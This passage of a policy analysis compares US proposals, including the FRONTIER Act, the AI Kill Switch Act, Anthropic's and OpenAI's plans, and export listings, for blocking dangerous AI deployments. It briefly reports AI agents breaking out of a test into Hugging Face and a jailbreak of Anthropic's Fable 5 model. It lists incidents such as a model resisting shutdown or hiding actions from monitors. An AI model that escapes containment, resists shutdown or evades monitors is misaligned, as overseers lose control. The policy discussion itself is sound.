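Officials would find it harder to write a control list for models than for satellites. A satellite camera's resolution stays the same after the satellite is sold, but a model's abilities depend partly on the tools and instructions its user provides, and someone may discover a new jailbreak the day after an official test. The satellite reform also took more than five years, from August 2009 to November 2014, while Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in three months. Still, a rough threshold would have given Anthropic a target. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control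 Past* pointed out that Commerce restricted Anthropic's models before the government was likely to have finished the benchmark for identifying dangerous ones.

AI customers can also leave much faster. A satellite operator places an order every few years, but a company that reaches a model through an API can switch to a rival in days, and back almost as easily. Reinsch, the former export control chief, includes both encryption and satellites in his CSIS list of technologies the government controlled too strictly. But he argues that leaks matter more now, because the United States has a capable competitor in AI. That is a good reason not to assume the relaxation of 2000 would be equally safe for AI.

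The Commerce Department and the NSA now have conflicts of interest that closely resemble the AEC's. Commerce promotes American AI abroad, restricts its export and houses CAISI, while the NSA tests models that it may also want to use. A separate regulator could avoid some of these conflicts, but it would face the same shortage of experts that worried congressional staff in the 1950s, and it would have to compete with AI companies' salaries.

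Reactors are easier to supervise than AI models. A plant takes years to build and stays in one place, so regulators can study the design before anyone is in danger, while a developer can release a new model to millions of people in a day. Reactor accident reports, like those in aviation, are also safer to publish than jailbreaks. Even the NRC became more secretive when it had to think about attackers. In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, it took its website offline and removed many documents before restoring it.

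Nuclear power is a better guide than encryption or satellites for models that misbehave on their own. The agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't working for a foreign spy. They exposed a weakness that other operators might share, as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse did, and those operators need the details before the same thing happens to them.

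## Who should be able to block a deployment, and under what rules?

Most of the detailed proposals would let the government block a dangerous model for a limited time, as long as it gives written reasons and the developer can appeal. They disagree mainly about who should decide and what evidence to require. Congress hasn't passed any of them. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would fix several problems with the June letter to Anthropic. But it would leave the decision with the commerce secretary, and it could have kept Fable 5 offline for more than 18 days before a judge could review the order.

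### Two smaller reforms

BIS could keep using export controls but publish the rule instead of sending a private letter. Its control list already has a series, 0Y521, for items it hasn't yet classified permanently. If the Defense and State departments agree, BIS can add an item that gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. The listing lasts a year unless BIS extends it. In January 2020 BIS used the series for software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images, requiring a license for every destination except Canada. The entry described what the software had to do, so companies could check their own products against it.

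Mayer Brown has suggested a similar approach for models. It would address most of the Cato Institute's complaints about the June letter, which were that companies couldn't know the rule, couldn't adjust to it in advance and weren't treated the same as their rivals. Cato also doubted that export law covers AI models at all, which a listing can't settle. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that officials enforce export controls by tracking serial numbers and visiting sites, but that nothing in the June directive stopped an American from asking Fable 5 a question and forwarding the answer abroad.

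The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the current voluntary testing and adding outside checks. The Pentagon would appoint assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and centers run by the nonprofit MITRE. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does. Federal agencies would still make the final decisions. The research centers don't take money from the developers they would assess, but many depend on Pentagon contracts, so they would be more independent of AI companies than of the NSA, whose work they would be checking.

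### What Anthropic and OpenAI want

Two days before the June letter, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to airplanes and called for a regulator like the FAA. Qualified third parties would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks.

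Anthropic (2026) published a framework with more detail. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Its options for limiting the regulator are unusually strict. In one version the agency couldn't act on its own opinion of a model's risk. It could act only if:

- the developer hadn't completed and published the required reports and evaluations
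- the outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the evaluator or the developer itself found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards

In another option the agency would have to sue to get a remedy, though it could impose temporary measures in an emergency.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The revenue and spending thresholds weaken that charge, because they exempt most startups. But a startup that grew large enough to challenge Anthropic would have to comply.

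OpenAI's June blueprint includes no power to block a deployment. Khan (2026) explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but the developer could release the model whatever the result, or if CAISI missed its deadline. Developers would remain liable for severe harm.

This goes further toward having no blocking power than the free-market critics of the June letter propose. Cato wants Congress to pass a framework for AI, and R Street wants rules that are durable and predictable. But R Street also argues persuasively against any blocking power, because later administrations can use it against whichever company becomes inconvenient. Liability avoids this problem, since no official has to guess which models are dangerous. But people can usually sue only after the harm, and an engineered disease could do more damage than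 any developer could pay for.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on July 23, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). It went to two House committees the same day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of early September.

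The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, with the same thresholds for deaths and damage, but it also covers help with cyber weapons.

The secretary could first issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgment. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made new findings. The bill would also create licensed private verifiers for the largest developers. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

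The power covers models a developer is still building or using internally, which matters after the breach at Hugging Face. The secretary could also stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, which export rules generally can't do, although a court might treat such a ban as a prior restraint on speech.

The bill would make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A future secretary might try to avoid this limit by citing a different reason, such as diversion to foreign military intelligence. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

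### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to slow, restrict or shut down their systems. The secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, could order them to use it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

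The secretary can use this power only after finding that a "covered incident" has occurred, such as a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, pursuing a goal nobody intended, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The response must be proportionate to the incident.

The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This makes sense for a test meant to provoke bad behavior, but it could also exclude the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the models left their controlled environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing inside one. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably reply that the breach still falls under "other structured testing", which has no such definition.

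### A new department or agency

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a cabinet department for AI. Their bill would pause advanced AI development until the department had rules in place, and developers would then need federal approval before deployment. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, also describes a permanent ban on superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies. The summary doesn't mention an appeal.

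Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill's sponsors themselves describe AI already in use as having the traits they want to ban. The bill's definition of superintelligence does seem too broad, since it includes any system that someone could easily modify to match human performance across a wide range of tasks. When the sponsors unveiled the bill in September, it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

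A bill from Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, would put the Energy Department in charge of mandatory testing and fine companies that don't comply at least $1 million a day. The latest action listed in Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is the bill's referral to a Senate committee in September 2025. All four bills will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

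Rasser proposes turning CAISI into an independent agency that would conduct a routine 30-day review before each release. In an emergency, the agency would have 72 hours to check a specific claim before issuing a temporary order, and 30 days to publish written findings. The order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines.

| Design | Sponsor | Trigger | Who decides | Remedy | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
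| Published export listing | Mayer Brown suggested the approach | A model meets published technical criteria | BIS, with Defense and State | License for exports | To Commerce; very limited court review |
| Blocking after outside assessment | Dario Amodei and Anthropic | An assessment finds unacceptable risk, or is missing or flawed | An agency, or a judge if the agency has to sue | Fines, a bar on new models, limits on existing ones | Expedited court review |
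| Outside assessors and partner criteria | Federation of American Scientists | A developer volunteers a model | Federal agencies, after outside assessment | None | None described |
| FRONTIER Act | Reps. Obernolte and Trahan | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Temporary suspension or restriction | Hearing at Commerce; federal court after a final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Reps. Lieu and Moran | A covered incident has occurred | Homeland security secretary | Slowing, restricting or shutting down a system | Petition within 48 hours; D.C. Circuit within 60 days |
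| AI department | Sen. Sanders and Rep. Casar | Any deployment of advanced AI | New cabinet department | Refusal of approval; a ban on superintelligence | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Testing without blocking | OpenAI | Release of a frontier model | The developer | Liability after harm | Ordinary courts |

### June 2026 under the FRONTIER Act

Under the bill, Lutnick would have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger was too urgent for that. But the bill sets no minimum notice period, so he could have argued that Friday's phone calls were enough. His order would also have had to describe the danger and any fix that would remove it, the former in reasonable detail, and state what would get the order lifted. Anthropic received no such explanation on June 12.

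A provisional order needs little proof, but Anthropic could have asked for a hearing. Lutnick would then have had to hand over all the information he relied on and show that it supported the order. That would presumably have included Amazon's report and any NSA assessment, since the hearing provision makes no exception for classified material.

Anthropic could then have argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The bill partly supports this argument, because weapons assistance counts only if it "is not publicly available". But a separate exemption for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than an AI model.

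**Scope.** Lutnick could have restricted particular users or uses, or let Fable 5 stay online with a new safeguard. He wouldn't have needed to present a general safety concern as a problem with foreigners. He would also have had to separately justify restricting Mythos 5.

The order might have lasted longer, though. Anthropic could have applied to have it lifted and received an answer within 14 days, or by June 26 if it had applied immediately. If Lutnick had refused, the provisional order could have continued until July 27. No court could have reviewed whether the evidence justified the provisional order until he issued a final one.

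### June 2026 under Anthropic's plan

The strictest version of Anthropic's plan would probably have produced no order. Outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 before its launch. Unless the required evaluation was missing or inadequate, officials would have had to persuade the independent evaluator that Amazon's finding changed the overall risk. They would then have had to go to court, though perhaps not for temporary measures. The evaluator's review would have been public, apart from confidential material. Any restriction would have had to apply the same standard to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 if that model had equivalent abilities.

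This would have been a better outcome than the shutdown if Anthropic was right about the flaw, but it could have been dangerously slow if officials were right. The framework doesn't explain how an evaluator should handle an urgent finding that arrives two days after a launch, and developers don't have to report a jailbreak that hasn't caused harm. Rasser's 72-hour review would handle such cases better, because an agency that had already tested the model could focus on the new claim.

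### Slow or captured regulators

A regulator is captured when it starts serving the industry it supervises. The FAA, Amodei's model for AI regulation, shows how this can happen. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and a House investigation in 2020 concluded that the FAA had delegated too much. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness, because each of the largest developers would hire its own verifier. Commerce could revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, but the verifier would still have a reason to be lenient if it wanted to keep its client.

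In its framework, Anthropic suggests rating evaluators and randomly assigning the best ones to developers, which would be a better system. Rasser would fund the agency from taxes instead of industry fees and restrict officials from moving straight to jobs at AI companies. He also argues that the existing system is already captured, because officials acted on Amazon's private report in June without a public record or independent validation.

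An agency's speed depends partly on its funding. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at about 30 and cites an estimate that a properly equipped center would cost $84 million a year. Khan points out that under OpenAI's plan, a slow CAISI would only miss its deadline. If release required approval, a slow agency would hold up every developer.

### Political misuse

The Center for American Progress worries that a president could secretly demand changes to what a model says in exchange for permission to release it, or approve only models from companies in which his family had invested. It gives no evidence that either has happened. The general concern is still reasonable, because a federal judge has found that the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

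Moving the power from a security agency to a safety regulator wouldn't solve this by itself. Rasser relies partly on fixed terms for the agency's leaders. FTC commissioners also had fixed terms, and the law allowed their removal only for cause, but President Trump fired both Democratic commissioners in March 2025. Supporters of security agencies can also argue that in an emergency, officials who can see classified intelligence and who answer to an elected president should decide.

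It may therefore be more useful to limit what the official can do. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override, whichever law an administration uses. The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to send each order to Congress within three days, but it doesn't require publication of provisional orders. It also bars lawsuits against provisional orders, except those claiming that the law itself or the secretary's authority under it is unconstitutional. A company that thought the secretary was punishing it for its speech might have to wait for a final order before suing, and there might never be one.

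Anthropic's option of making the agency sue offers the most protection, because a judge would make the decision, but it would also be the hardest to use quickly. A reasonable compromise would let an official block a model for a few days but require a judge's approval to extend the block.

### Testers without power

Separating testing from enforcement can leave nobody responsible for acting on a bad result. OpenAI's plan has this problem by design, since CAISI could find that a model was dangerous without being able to stop its release. The FRONTIER Act only partly solves the problem. A verifier must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary, but the secretary doesn't have to reply.

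The case for separation is that developers may be more candid with testers who can't punish them. The National Transportation Safety Board works this way. It investigates plane crashes but can't ground a plane, so it sends recommendations to the FAA, and the law gives the Transportation Department 90 days to respond. Congress could require the commerce secretary to answer a verifier's warning in writing within a few days and send the answer to Congress, so that the secretary couldn't quietly ignore the warning even though the verifier would have no power over the company.

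Replacing state laws too early could create another gap, and Khan warns that Congress might override them before federal testing works. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause targets laws such as California's SB 53, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The clause has no delayed start date, but large developers would get at least a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping the state laws in force until the federal requirements take effect.
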